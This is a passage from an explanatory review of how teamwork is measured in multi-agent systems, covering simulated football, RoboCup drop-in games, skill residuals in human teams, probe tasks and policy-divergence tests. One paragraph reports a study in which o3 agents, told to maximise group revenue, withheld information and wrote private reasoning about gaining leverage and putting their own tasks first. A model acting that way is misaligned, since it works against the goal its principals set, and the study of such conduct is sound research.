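In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), Liu, Lever and colleagues trained simulated footballers with human-like bodies and 56 controllable joints. The agents first learned to move by imitating recordings of footballers, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played two against two. At 16 points during training, the researchers took the best three agents from a population of 16 and recorded 100 matches of 90 seconds for each, against a fixed set of opponents.

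Their measure of how well teammates avoid crowding the ball is called division of labour:

division of labour = 1 − (share of time both players are within 2 metres of the ball) / (share of time at least one is)

If at least one player is near the ball for 60% of the match and both are near it for 9%, the value is 1 − 0.09/0.60 = 0.85. The paper's main text describes the statistic more loosely, as the share of all time in which exactly one player is near the ball, which would give the same team 0.51. The formula follows the principle of dividing by opportunities, because a second player can crowd the ball only when the first is already there.

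Division of labour fell during roughly the first day of training, while both players were learning to run after the ball. It then rose to more than 0.85 by the end of training, at 80 billion steps. The time both players spent near the ball dropped, but the time at least one spent there stayed high, so the team did not raise its division-of-labour score by abandoning the ball.

Liu and colleagues counted successive touches by teammates at least 5 metres apart as passes. By the end of training, 6% of touches were passes, and about 40% of those passes travelled more than 10 metres, up from less than 20% after one day. The 6% figure depends on dribbling as well as passing. If a team that makes six passes in 100 touches learned to dribble with half as many touches, its six passes would make up about 12% of touches.

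Another statistic, territory, is the share of points on the pitch whose nearest player belongs to the team. If a team's players are nearest to 58 out of 100 evenly spaced points, its territory is 0.58. Teammates who stand side by side control little more ground than one of them would alone, so territory usually rises when they spread out. It doesn't measure whether the ground is useful.

Off-ball scoring opportunity, which comes from the analysis of human football, tries to include that usefulness. It estimates the chance that a player without the ball will soon receive it and score. For each point on the pitch, it multiplies three probabilities:

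opportunity = P(the receiver controls the ball there) × P(the ball goes there) × P(a shot from there scores)

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 multiply to give an opportunity of 0.018. Liu and colleagues calculated the opportunity at the start of each long pass, for the place where the receiver would collect the ball. The average rose during training although the agents earned no reward for raising it, and the researchers took this as a sign that receivers had learned to move into good positions.

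Better individual play could also have raised the measure. The researchers re-estimated running speed, ball speed and the chance of scoring from each distance at every stage of training. If agents become twice as likely to score from a given distance, the measure doubles for a receiver standing in the same place. Keeping these estimates fixed across stages would help separate better positioning from better shooting and running.

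Across agents from four training methods, those that passed more often and further tended to have higher Elo ratings. This correlation does not show that passing wins matches, because differences in individual skill could also produce it. In two of three runs with one of the methods, the players never learned to run and rolled across the floor instead, and a player that cannot run will both pass badly and lose.

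The later rise in division of labour may also have an individual explanation. One of the extra training rewards went to a player for running at the ball only if it was closer to the ball than its teammate, so the second player gained nothing from this reward by joining in. The same rule applied during the first day, when crowding increased, so it cannot explain the whole pattern. Following the rule also requires a player to take account of its teammate's position, which is a simple form of adjustment.

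### Rewarding the statistics directly

Passing and spreading out may be signs of good teamwork, so Liu and colleagues tried to encourage it by adding two rewards to the humanoid training. An agent received one for kicking the ball towards its teammate, and the team received the other for controlling more territory.

The new teams played reasonably well but generally worse than those without the extra rewards. Most of their movement and ball-handling statistics were similar, but the ball travelled towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average. The researchers suggest that the rewards gave the agents conflicting incentives. They also suspect that a population of 16 was too small to find a good balance among so many rewards.

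The penalty for clashes in the task-choosing game changed behaviour without affecting the score. In football, rewarding coordination seems to have made the play worse. In both cases, the reward also changes what can be concluded from the statistic. Wide spacing in a team rewarded for territory may only show that the agents learned what they were rewarded for, so evidence that the spacing helps has to come from match results.

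### Letting a program find the behaviours

All of these statistics require a researcher to decide first what teamwork looks like. For capture the flag, Jaderberg and colleagues instead had a program group similar moments of play, using a method inspired by research on how mice behave. They cut matches into two-second clips of 30 steps each and described each step with 56 yes-or-no facts about one player's situation, such as whether it could see its teammate, which room it was in and who held each flag.

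A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers and learned to rebuild the clip from them, which forced it to keep the clip's main features. The researchers then fitted 32 clusters to 400,000 compressed clips. They chose the number 32 themselves, so it does not mean that the agents had exactly 32 behaviours. Many clusters matched a recognisable behaviour, such as defending the home base, waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear or following a teammate. Counting how often each cluster occurred gave a profile of an agent's play.

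The agents' profiles changed a great deal over 450,000 training games. The agents began waiting in the opponents' base early in training. Midway through, they followed teammates very often, but they later mostly stopped, and towards the end they defended their home base more often again. Their profiles were closest to those of human players after about 200,000 games.

A player that stops following its teammate may be doing something more useful, such as guarding the flag while the teammate attacks. If a researcher had measured teamwork by following, though, the agents would have seemed to learn to cooperate and then forget. Following also doesn't prove cooperation, because two players heading home along the same corridor look much the same whether the second is protecting the first or just going the same way.

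The rise in home defence is also ambiguous. Training adjusted each agent's own internal rewards and roughly doubled the penalty for an opponent's capture. A larger penalty gives an agent more reason to defend, whatever its teammate does. The clusters can reveal behaviours nobody thought to look for, but each clip shows only what a player did, and a researcher still has to find out whether the teammate influenced that behaviour.

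### Comparing a count with what happens without teamwork

How high a division of labour of 0.85 is depends on what players would score if they ignored each other. In the earlier example, at least one player was near the ball 60% of the time and both were near it 9% of the time. If the two players spent equal time there, each was near the ball 34.5% of the time. If those times had been unrelated, both players would have been near the ball 11.9% of the time and at least one 57.1% of the time. The division of labour would then have been 1 − 0.119/0.571, or about 0.79, compared with the actual 0.85.

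Most of the 0.85 would therefore have come without any coordination. The score without coordination also rises when players stay away from the ball. If each were near it only 17% of the time, unrelated movements would give 0.91. In real matches, both players react to the same ball, which tends to bring them together, so the right baseline could be lower than these figures. Even so, a single value of the statistic is hard to interpret without a baseline.

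The same check works for conflicts. If five free agents each choose at random from five available tasks, they produce an average of 1.3 conflicts and 1.6 idle agents. The team that chose tasks 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 had two conflicts and two idle agents, which is slightly worse than chance. With 12 tasks available, random choice leaves an average of only 0.77 agents idle, so two idle agents would be much worse than chance.

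Cardei and colleagues compare trained methods only with each other, so their results show which team clashes less but not whether any team clashes less than random agents would. The simple calculation cannot give the clash rate for random agents here, because the number of free agents and available tasks changes throughout an episode. A researcher would need to run random agents through the whole game and count their clashes.

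Random play is a poor baseline in games that demand physical skill. The weakest fixed opponent in the humanoid study acted at random and never touched the ball, so Liu and colleagues could not calculate a passing rate for it. Almost any trained player would beat it, even without teamwork. A fairer baseline is an agent that plays well but does not cooperate. The humanoid players after one day of training are close to this, since they could already run and win the ball but still crowded around it. However, they were also weaker than later players at everything else, so comparing against them does not fully separate teamwork from skill.

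Simple rules can also produce an orderly pattern without teammates adjusting to each other. If one footballer chases the ball only in the left half of the pitch and the other only in the right half, they will rarely crowd it, even if neither can see the other. Two predators can likewise catch prey together without either moving to cut off its escape. In the task-choosing game, all five agents start at the same point. If each takes the nearest task, they all clash at the first step and four of them idle. If the first agent always takes the nearest task, the second takes the second nearest and so on, none clash at that step. Neither rule involves watching a teammate. The second is a convention, and it could fail when a new teammate follows a different rule.

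Counts from ordinary matches cannot distinguish these rules from real adjustment if both lead to the same moves. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as staging a passing chance and moving the teammate to the other side.

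## Subtracting individual skill from team results

If the members of a team contributed nothing but individual skill, a researcher who knew how good each of them was could predict the team's results. A team that does better than predicted may owe the difference to teamwork. Statisticians call this difference a residual:

teamwork = actual result − result predicted from individual skill

The residual also contains everything else the prediction missed, such as luck or unmeasured skills. Its value as evidence of teamwork depends on how the researcher measures skill and combines the members' skills into one prediction.

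### Pick-up games of robot football

RoboCup, an international robotics competition, has a challenge in which organisers mix football-playing programs from different entrants into new teams. The programs control simulated humanoid robots in ten-minute games without goalkeepers. The challenge tests ad hoc teamwork, which means playing with unfamiliar teammates without having agreed on anything in advance. Organisers ranked entrants by average goal difference, but the entrants that did well also tended to do well in the main competition, where each fields its own team. In *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine and Stone (2017) suspected that the ranking mostly reflected individual skill, so they tried to subtract the effect of skill from the results.

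The method was tested on agents whose skill and teamwork were controlled. Five agents differed only in their maximum walking speed, which ranged from 60% to 100% of the limit. Each pair of agents played 100 games, with each team made up of copies of one agent. The average goal difference served as the measure of the pair's relative skill. The fastest agent beat the others by an average of 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals, with the largest margin against the slowest.

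The predicted goal difference between two mixed teams is the average relative skill over all pairs of opponents. If the 100% and 60% agents play the 90% and 80% agents, the four relative skills are 0.24, 0.78, −1.32 and −0.71, so the first team's predicted loss is about 0.25 goals.

An agent's skill score is its average predicted goal difference over all possible mixed games. The differences between the other agents cancel out, which leaves a short formula for N agents in teams of K:

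skill(a) = sum of a's relative skill against every other agent / (K × (N − 1))

This is the agent's average advantage over the others divided by K, because it makes up only one part in K of its team.

MacAlpine and Stone then made a second version of each agent, designed to be a bad teammate. A normal agent goes to the ball if it is the closest member of its team, and otherwise waits two metres behind the ball. The second version goes to the ball even if an unfamiliar teammate is closer or already there. It behaves normally among its own copies, so both versions have the same skill score.

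With ten agents in teams of five, the divisor is 5 × 9 = 45. The fastest agent's goal differences each count twice, because there are two versions of every slower agent, and its equally fast twin adds zero:

skill = 2 × (1.73 + 1.36 + 0.78 + 0.24) / 45 = 0.183

There are 126 ways to split ten agents into two teams of five. The researchers ran ten games with each split, for 1,260 games in total. The fastest normal agent had an average goal difference of 0.204, so its teamwork score was 0.204 − 0.183 = 0.021. Its crowding twin averaged 0.109, so its score was 0.109 − 0.183 = −0.074.

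| Maximum speed | Skill | Goal difference, normal | Goal difference, crowding | Teamwork, normal | Teamwork, crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.183 | 0.204 | 0.109 | 0.021 | −0.074 |
| 90% | 0.110 | 0.123 | −0.018 | 0.013 | −0.128 |
| 80% | 0.000 | 0.087 | −0.101 | 0.087 | −0.101 |
| 70% | −0.118 | 0.017 | −0.169 | 0.135 | −0.051 |
| 60% | −0.174 | −0.055 | −0.196 | 0.119 | −0.022 |

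All five normal agents scored above all five crowding agents. Ranking by goal difference alone would have put the fastest crowding agent third out of ten, ahead of three normal agents.

Only 0.035 goals separate the lowest normal agent from the highest crowding one, and some agents' average goal differences moved by as much as 0.05 when MacAlpine and Stone used half of the games. Comparisons between agents of the same speed are safer because the skill scores cancel. In those comparisons, crowding made results worse by 0.095 to 0.188 goals per game.

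The scores are also relative. One team's goals count against the other, so the teamwork scores of all the agents add up to zero, apart from rounding. The average is therefore the same for any pool, however good or bad its agents are as teammates.

### Weak agents that look like good teammates

In the table, slower agents tend to have higher teamwork scores. This bias was larger in MacAlpine and Stone's second tournament, which included speeds down to 40%. The slowest agent had a skill score of −0.710 but a goal difference of only −0.270, so its teamwork score was 0.440, the highest in the tournament, although it followed the same strategy as the other normal agents. A crowding agent with 50% speed had a teamwork score of −0.004, above normal agents with speeds of 70%, 85% and 90%.

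A likely reason is that a whole team of slow players rarely reaches the ball first, while a single slow player can leave the ball to faster teammates. The prediction assumes that slowness is proportionally as harmful in both cases.

To correct the bias, the researchers used reference agents that have the same teamwork but different skill. For each one they calculated the offset that would bring its teamwork score to zero, and then drew a curve through these offsets. The curve gives an offset for any other agent, based on its skill:

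normalised teamwork = teamwork + offset at the agent's skill level

At 50% speed, the offset of −0.121 moves the normal agent's score from 0.097 to −0.024 and the crowding agent's from −0.004 to −0.125. The researchers had left the normal agents with 50% and 90% speed out of the curve, so these two provide a check. Both should score zero, and they scored −0.024 and 0.020. The three crowding agents scored between −0.125 and −0.196.

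### The 2015 RoboCup entrants

MacAlpine and Stone next scored the ten programs released after the 2015 challenge, along with five reference agents. Fifteen agents can form 378,378 pairings of five-agent teams, so the researchers played 1,000 games and estimated the remaining results. Their model adds up a strength for each agent, an effect for each pair of teammates and an effect for each pair of opponents. The teammate effects are a form of interaction term, the part of a team's result left after adding up what each member achieves without the others. When the researchers estimated the full results of the two earlier tournaments from half of the games, using this model lowered the mean squared error by about 50% and 70%.

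UTAustinVilla, the researchers' own team, came first with a normalised score of 0.375. Its players deliberately avoid running into teammates, while most of the agents with low teamwork scores got in their teammates' way when going to the ball. These observations support the ranking at the top and bottom.

Below first place, the ranking depends heavily on the curve. Teams of HfutEngine3D copies lost by an average of about 5.6 goals, yet HfutEngine3D had the highest uncorrected teamwork score of the ten entrants, 0.654. An offset of −1.100 reduced this to −0.446 and put it eighth. That offset is larger than the −1.019 for the slowest reference agent, even though HfutEngine3D is the stronger of the two. The curve is a polynomial that passes through all five reference points, and it can swing widely where the points are far apart. Joining them with straight lines would give HfutEngine3D a score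 of about −0.12 and fifth place, with UTAustinVilla still first.

### Measuring skill without measuring teamwork

Teams of identical agents may already coordinate, and MacAlpine and Stone acknowledge that this could affect their skill scores. In their 2015 study, the reference agents told identical teammates where they were kicking the ball, and the teammates ran there.

Suppose two agents run and kick equally well, but copies of the first also use a private signal to pass to each other, and so beat copies of the second by two goals. In mixed games, the signal is useless and both agents do equally well. The first agent gets the higher skill score and the lower teamwork score, even though only its copies have shown any teamwork. The method is therefore better suited to measuring how agents play with unfamiliar teammates than how well a settled team works together. Cross-play, which pairs agents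 from separate training runs, is a more direct test of play with unfamiliar teammates.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models, avoids the problem by using a baseline with no teammates to coordinate with. It gives each of two agents part of the information for a task and compares the pair with a single agent that has all of it. The single agent may revise its answer once, because the members of a pair can correct each other as they talk. This baseline requires a task that one agent can do alone, so it doesn't suit football, where no single player can stand in for a whole team.

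### Does skill add up?

To set up even matches, online games also predict team results from individual skill. TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft, gives each player an estimated skill and a margin of uncertainty, and rates a team by adding up its members' estimates. Like Elo, it adjusts the ratings after each match.

These adjustments can hide teamwork. If two players keep winning because they cooperate well, the system raises both ratings until they predict the wins. The residual shrinks towards zero, and the pair's teamwork now counts as individual skill. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure skill elsewhere, such as in solo matches.

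Adding up the ratings is also only one way to combine them. Suppose players with Elo ratings of 1,600 and 1,400 face two players rated 1,500. The totals are equal, so the first team's expected win rate is 50%. If the best player on each team decided the match, the expected rate would be 64%, and if the weakest did, it would be 36%. If the first team actually won 60% of its matches, its residual under these three rules would be +10, −4 and +24 percentage points respectively, so the same results could be read as good or bad teamwork depending on the rule.

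*Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games* (Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues, 2021) compared these three rules on more than 100,000 matches from three games. Rating a team by its best member usually gave the most accurate predictions. Among top players of League of Legends, a five-a-side battle game, Elo ratings predicted the winner 76.1% of the time with this rule and 61.3% with the sum. But the researchers chose the top players by their latest ratings and tested the predictions on those players' first ten games. Early winners are more likely to end up with high ratings, so this choice may have inflated the accuracy. With all players included, every rule was right only about half the time in League of Legends. In the shooting game Counter-Strike, the sum then matched or slightly beat the best-member rule.

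*Never Too Much* (Long, Graf and Bilalić, 2024) examined 42 seasons across seven European football leagues and found that teams with more skilled players were consistently more successful, with no sign that extra talent eventually harms a team. This does not establish that each extra skilled player adds the same amount. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert member, even when they knew which member was the expert, because they tended to compromise between opinions. Such a team would have a negative residual under both an additive prediction and one based on its best member.

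### What is left over in human teams

A single residual could be luck, but a player whose teams keep beating their predictions with different teammates is probably contributing something the prediction missed. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) tested people individually on problem-solving tasks and then randomly assigned each of them to several teams of three. Some people consistently raised their teams above the predicted score. These team players did better on a test of social intelligence but did not differ from others in IQ, personality, education or gender. The link with social intelligence makes it more likely that the residual reflects teamwork, not just problem-solving skill that the individual tests missed.

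Similarly, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people's ability to collaborate with an AI correlates only moderately with their ability to solve problems alone, so the best solo performers do not always perform best with an AI.

Elbert, Kosse and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Team Success?*, applied the residual method to 1.6 million team matches of Age of Empires 2, a strategy video game with teams of two to four. They took each player's skill from solo matches and used half of the team matches to learn how skill and experience predict wins. They then calculated:

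residual = result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) − predicted probability of winning

A team with a 40% chance of winning gets a residual of +0.6 if it wins and −0.4 if it loses. A player's "team player effect" is the average residual over all that player's matches. Plus-minus ratings in sport similarly credit players with their team's results while they are on the pitch. Elbert and colleagues needed at least 25 matches per player for a usable estimate, and only 23% of players had that many.

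In the other half of the matches, a one-standard-deviation advantage in the team player effect raised a team's odds of winning by 54%, which gives a win rate of about 61% in an otherwise even match. Individual skill mattered roughly twice as much, but in larger teams its influence shrank and the team player effect grew stronger.

The effect evidently persists from match to match, but it may not be entirely teamwork. A player who has improved in team matches but rarely plays alone may have an outdated solo rating. If so, that player's teams will beat their predictions even if the player ignores their teammates. Elbert and colleagues had no test of social intelligence to help rule this out.

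Teammates' shared history might also explain residuals. Mukherjee, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Prior shared success predicts victory in team competitions*, counted how many past matches each pair of teammates had won together. If the three pairs in a team of three have won four, two and zero matches together, the team's prior shared success is two. They first predicted score differences from the players' average skill statistics and, in the four sports, the teams' identities. They then added the difference in prior shared success as a predictor.

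| Competition | Matches | Variation explained without shared success | Variation explained with it | Winners predicted correctly, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 1,315 | 24.4% | 25.6% | 69%, 71% |
| Football (English Premier League) | 380 | 28.4% | 31.0% | 73%, 76% |
| Cricket (Indian Premier League) | 74 | 26.9% | 42.5% | 71%, 78% |
| Baseball (MLB) | 2,422 | 6.4% | 10.5% | 59%, 65% |
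| Dota 2 (five-a-side video game) | 4,357 | 0.9% | 2.3% | 54%, 56% |

Shared success improved the predictions in all five competitions, but it may partly be another measure of skill, because good players win more matches, including those they play together. Two baseball results are consistent with this explanation. Baseball players act more independently than basketball players or footballers, yet shared success explained more additional variation in baseball than in either of those sports. Shared success among the infielders, who have to field together, had no significant effect in the 2013 season.

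Elbert and colleagues counted all the matches teammates had played together, not just their wins, and found that this added almost nothing to their predictions. The two studies cover different games, but the contrast suggests that the predictive value may come more from winning together than from playing together. Familiarity did slightly strengthen the team player effect, so shared experience may still help some teams.

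### Failing to help and failing to finish

Comparisons with solo scores show similar patterns in language models. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that do well alone can do far worse in simple teamwork. In *TeamBench* (2026), teams beat a single agent by 15.7 points on the 20% of tasks where that agent scored lowest, but trailed it by 6.8 to 10.1 points on the 60% where it scored highest. Chance may exaggerate this pattern, because a task where the single agent was unlucky can land in the low-scoring group and make the team appear to have helped.

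A low team score also doesn't show whether the agents failed to help each other or failed to do their own work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separates the two by automating parts of the teamwork. Ten copies of a language model play for 20 rounds, and each always has two tasks that require four pieces of information. Other agents hold most of the pieces, and a public directory lists who has what. Asking and sharing are free, and the agents are instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asks, shares and submits completes about 204 tasks.

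In one test, the system sends every necessary request automatically, and the agents decide whether to share. Completing few tasks suggests that the agents fail to help. In the other test, the system answers every request automatically, and the agents only have to ask for what they need and submit finished tasks. A low score suggests that they fail to do the work. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total.

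| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests helping) | Answers automated (tests own work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
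| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly when nothing was automated, but for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well once the system made requests for it, while o3 did well once it no longer depended on other agents to share. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Individual skill is harder to separate from teamwork for o3-mini. Automating requests should have made its work easier, but its output fell from 50.4% to 17.2%. Its agents still answered 76.5% of the requests, but they submitted only 60.7% of the tasks they had the information to finish, down from 95.4%. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low output to withheld or delayed information, but these figures suggest that o3-mini's agents were also failing to finish their own work, perhaps because the number of requests distracted them.

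The evidence that o3 withheld information is stronger. The researchers found language about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first in 39.3% of o3's private reasoning notes, and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. When they gave agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information shared, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 75% with the bonus but by 99% with explicit instructions to ask, share and submit. Those instructions address both kinds of failure, so it is unclear from the larger gain which one had limited its output.

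## Staging situations and changing what agents see

In an ordinary match, the ball, the opponents and the teammate all move at once, so it is hard to tell which of them an agent responded to. Two kinds of controlled test address this problem without retraining the agents. A probe task is a staged situation in which cooperating is clearly the better choice. Researchers place the players, let them act and record what they do. Counterfactual policy divergence measures how much an agent's action probabilities change when researchers move one object in its view, such as a teammate.

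### A staged chance to pass

In the two-a-side football game from 2019, Liu and colleagues gave one player the ball and put both opponents in front of that player, in the centre of the pitch. They placed the player's teammate on the left or the right. A player that dribbles straight ahead runs into both opponents, while a pass to the side goes around them.

The teammate's side has to vary because an agent may kick the same way wherever its teammate is. An agent that always kicks right will often reach a teammate on the right, but will fail when the teammate is on the left.

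Liu and colleagues tested the same agent after 5 billion and 80 billion training steps. They counted successful passes and interceptions in the first 100 time steps (five seconds) of each of 100 episodes.

| Training steps | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

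An episode can contain more than one of these events, so 76 passes does not mean that 76% of episodes had a pass. Early in training, the agent always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate stood. Its 31 passes with the teammate on the right may just mean that it tended to drift right.

The later agent passed to both sides. If each episode could contain only one pass, and a teammate could receive the ball only on its own side, a passer that ignored the teammate's position could make at most 100 passes across the two sets of 100 episodes, because each kick could reach a teammate on only one side. The later agent made 132. This is good evidence that the players were adjusting, but the limit of 100 is not strict because both assumptions can fail. In one recorded episode the two players passed the ball back and forth, and a receiver can also run across the pitch to meet a badly aimed kick, in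 which case the receiver is the one adjusting.

Better ball control probably explains some of the fall in interceptions. But a player can't choose which way to kick through ball control alone, so the results for the two sides are more informative about teamwork than the overall improvement.

A low score is evidence of poor teamwork only if passing is the better choice for the agents being tested. A strong dribbler might do as well alone. One way to check is to force the agent to pass in some episodes and dribble in others, and compare how often its team scores.

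### Scoring the first kick

Liu and colleagues (2021) gave their humanoid footballers a similar five-second test. They placed the passer deep in its own half with the ball nearby, and the receiver near the centre line, on either wing with equal probability. They drew two defenders from their fixed set of opponents and placed them near the centre. They varied the exact positions slightly.

The score depends on the passer's first touch:

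- 1 if the ball goes forward towards the receiver's side
- 0 if it goes forward towards the other side
- 0.5 if it goes backwards or a defender touches it first

The probe score is the average over many episodes. A player that always kicks forward and to the right scores 0.5, because the receiver is there half the time.

The score fell below 0.5 early in training and reached 0.6 by the end. Liu and colleagues describe this as kicking to the receiver's wing 60% of the time. The share among forward kicks could be somewhat higher because of the half points. For example, if a fifth of episodes scored 0.5, the passer would need to choose the correct side in 62.5% of the others to average 0.6.

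A score of 0.6 is modest, since a player would also get it by aiming at its teammate in one episode out of five and picking a side at random in the rest. The test may understate the players' teamwork, because the first touch could start a dribble that leads to a pass later. The best trained agent decisively beat all the fixed opponents in full matches, so the defenders may also have been too weak to make passing necessary.

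Small samples make such scores unreliable. An agent that picks a side at random will choose correctly on at least 60% of kicks in about a quarter of 20-kick tests, but in only about 3% of 100-kick tests.

### Does the agent expect a pass to pay off?

A player might kick towards its teammate without having learned that this helps the team score. To investigate, Liu and colleagues used the agents' value estimates, which are learned predictions of future reward. The agents have a separate estimate for the reward from scoring goals.

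Pass-value correlation measures whether this estimate is higher when the ball is heading towards the receiver's side. The researchers took the starting positions from the probe task and gave the ball different velocities that would bring it to the forward left or forward right within one second. They marked each case 1 if the ball was heading towards the receiver's side and 0 otherwise, and correlated these marks with the value estimates.

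Suppose the estimates are 0.5 and 0.3 in two cases where the ball goes towards the receiver, and 0.4 and 0.2 in two cases where it goes the other way. The correlation between the estimate and the ball's direction is then 0.45. It would be 1 if the estimate had one value whenever the ball went towards the receiver and a single lower value whenever it went the other way.

The correlation between the ball's direction and the estimates was negative for roughly the first ten hours of training. By the end it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for both passer and receiver, which means the ball's direction accounted for roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in the estimates.

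The agents had therefore learned that the team was more likely to score when the ball went to the teammate's side. They could have learned this even with an uncooperative teammate, because one that always dribbles and shoots alone can still score when the ball is on its side.

### Moving one object at a time

Probe tasks test one situation that the researcher has chosen. Counterfactual policy divergence can cover many situations and doesn't require a correct answer. The researcher records an agent's action probabilities in a scene, moves one object while leaving everything else in place, and records the probabilities again. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets, averaged over many scenes and new positions, measures the object's influence:

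CPD(b) = average of D(policy with object b moved ‖ policy in the original scene)

In this example, a player on the ball has three options, and its teammate starts on the left.

| Teammate's position | Pass left | Pass right | Dribble | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the left (original) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Further forward on the left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| On the right | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
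| Far behind | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The average over the three new positions is 0.42 nats. If moving the ball gave an average of 1.68 nats, the ball would have four times as much influence as the teammate.

In the 2019 game, Liu and colleagues tried ten alternatives at every step. The ball had the strongest influence on the policy. The other players' influence stayed flat until about 5 billion training steps and then increased. Moving the teammate changed the policy more than moving either opponent, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps.

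An increase over training can be misleading, because the divergence also depends on how random the agent's actions are. The football agents draw their actions from bell-shaped distributions. If moving an object shifts the centre of such a distribution but not its width, the divergence is:

D = (shift)² / (2 × width²)

A shift of 1 gives 0.5 nats when the width is 1, and 2 nats when the width is 0.5. An agent that acts less randomly after more training can therefore show a higher divergence for the same shift. This may have happened in 2019, because training gradually reduced the bonus that kept actions varied. Comparing objects at the same stage of training largely avoids the problem, because the width affects all of them.

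Liu and colleagues found that after about five hours of training, the ball had 40 times as much influence on a humanoid player as its teammate did, and 700 times as much as either opponent. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to less than 5 for the teammate and less than 10 for the opponents.

The teammate's influence grew relative to the ball's, but the opponents' influence grew even more. At first, the teammate had 17.5 times as much influence as an opponent (700/40). By the end, it had only about twice as much, if the final ratios were close to 5 and 10. The agents had learned to respond to other players in general, so the change is not specifically a sign of teamwork.

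### Unrealistic scenes, memory and avoidance

Moving an object at random can create a scene that would never occur in play, such as a teammate standing alone in a far corner during a close passing move. The agent has not been trained on such scenes, so its reaction may be weak evidence of how it normally plays. Drawing the new position from similar moments in recorded matches would reduce this problem.

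Changing what an agent sees is also harder to interpret when the agent has memory. If it remembers its teammate on the left and suddenly sees it on the right, it may react to the contradiction as well as to the new position. In 2019, Liu and colleagues measured the divergence only for agents without memory.

The humanoid players did have memory, so the researchers measured them at the first time step, with the memory in a random state. This also made the scenes more realistic, because humanoid matches begin with the players and ball scattered at random over the central part of the pitch. However, the results cover only the start of a match, not attacks in progress or anything an agent has learned about its teammate during play.

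Even in realistic scenes, a high divergence does not show that an agent is cooperating, because it measures how much behaviour changes, not whether the change helps the team. In the example above, the agent passes to whichever side its teammate is on. An agent that always kicks to the opposite side would have the same divergence of 0.90 when the teammate moved from left to right.

The early humanoid players may have been avoiding each other in this way. They tended to kick the ball to the side away from the receiver, and their value estimates were higher when it went there. Liu and colleagues suggest that the players may have been trying not to obstruct each other. Only the teammate closer to the ball was rewarded for running at it, which also gave each player a reason to track the other even when not planning to pass.

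A probe task can show which way the agent adjusts, so the two tests work best together. If an agent responds strongly to its teammate but scores 0.5 on the probe task, it is probably using the teammate's position for something other than passing.

### Unit tests with difficult partners

A single probe task covers one kind of cooperation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) built a set of tasks for the kitchen game Overcooked. They borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check a program on specific inputs with known correct outputs. A behavioural unit test puts an agent in a specific situation and checks whether it does the right thing within a time limit.

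| Type of test | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| State of the kitchen | A finished soup is on the counter | Deliver it |
| State of the kitchen | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| Partner | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move aside |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |
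| Partner, with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

The correct response to the tests of the kitchen's state is roughly the same with any partner, so these tests mostly measure individual skill. The partner tests are more relevant to teamwork.

Knott and colleagues first listed situations that might cause trouble, then added more after watching trained agents and playing with them. They kept only situations where a person could see exactly what the agent should do. If the partner is empty-handed, for example, fetching a plate and fetching an onion can both be reasonable, so that situation makes a poor test. They also made several versions of each test with slightly different starting positions, because irrelevant details can change a learned agent's behaviour. The score was the average success rate over 50 runs.

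None of the trained agents scored above 65%. To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers ran a hand-designed agent that plans its tasks and can take its partner into account. It scored 86% on the kitchen tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the partner tests meant to require memory.

The last score is odd because the planning agent, which had no memory apart from a rule for getting unstuck, beat the trained agents, which did have memory. Passing these tests therefore doesn't prove that an agent remembered what its partner had been doing. An agent that always does the most urgent job will also cover for a partner who stands still. Pairing each test with one where the partner works normally would help, since the agent should take over only when the partner is idle.

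Agents' unit test scores and average reward did not always rise together. Knott and colleagues trained some agents from starting points taken from human games. These agents did better on the unit tests, but their average reward with a separate set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell, depending on the type of partner they had trained with. Training with a mixture of two types of simulated partner, instead of only imitations of human players, raised the reward but left the test scores about the same.

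An agent with a perfect score could still fail with some partners, because tests cover only the situations their designers thought of. Leaving out ambiguous situations also removes many of the moments when partners most need to work out each other's plans.

### Staged tests for language models

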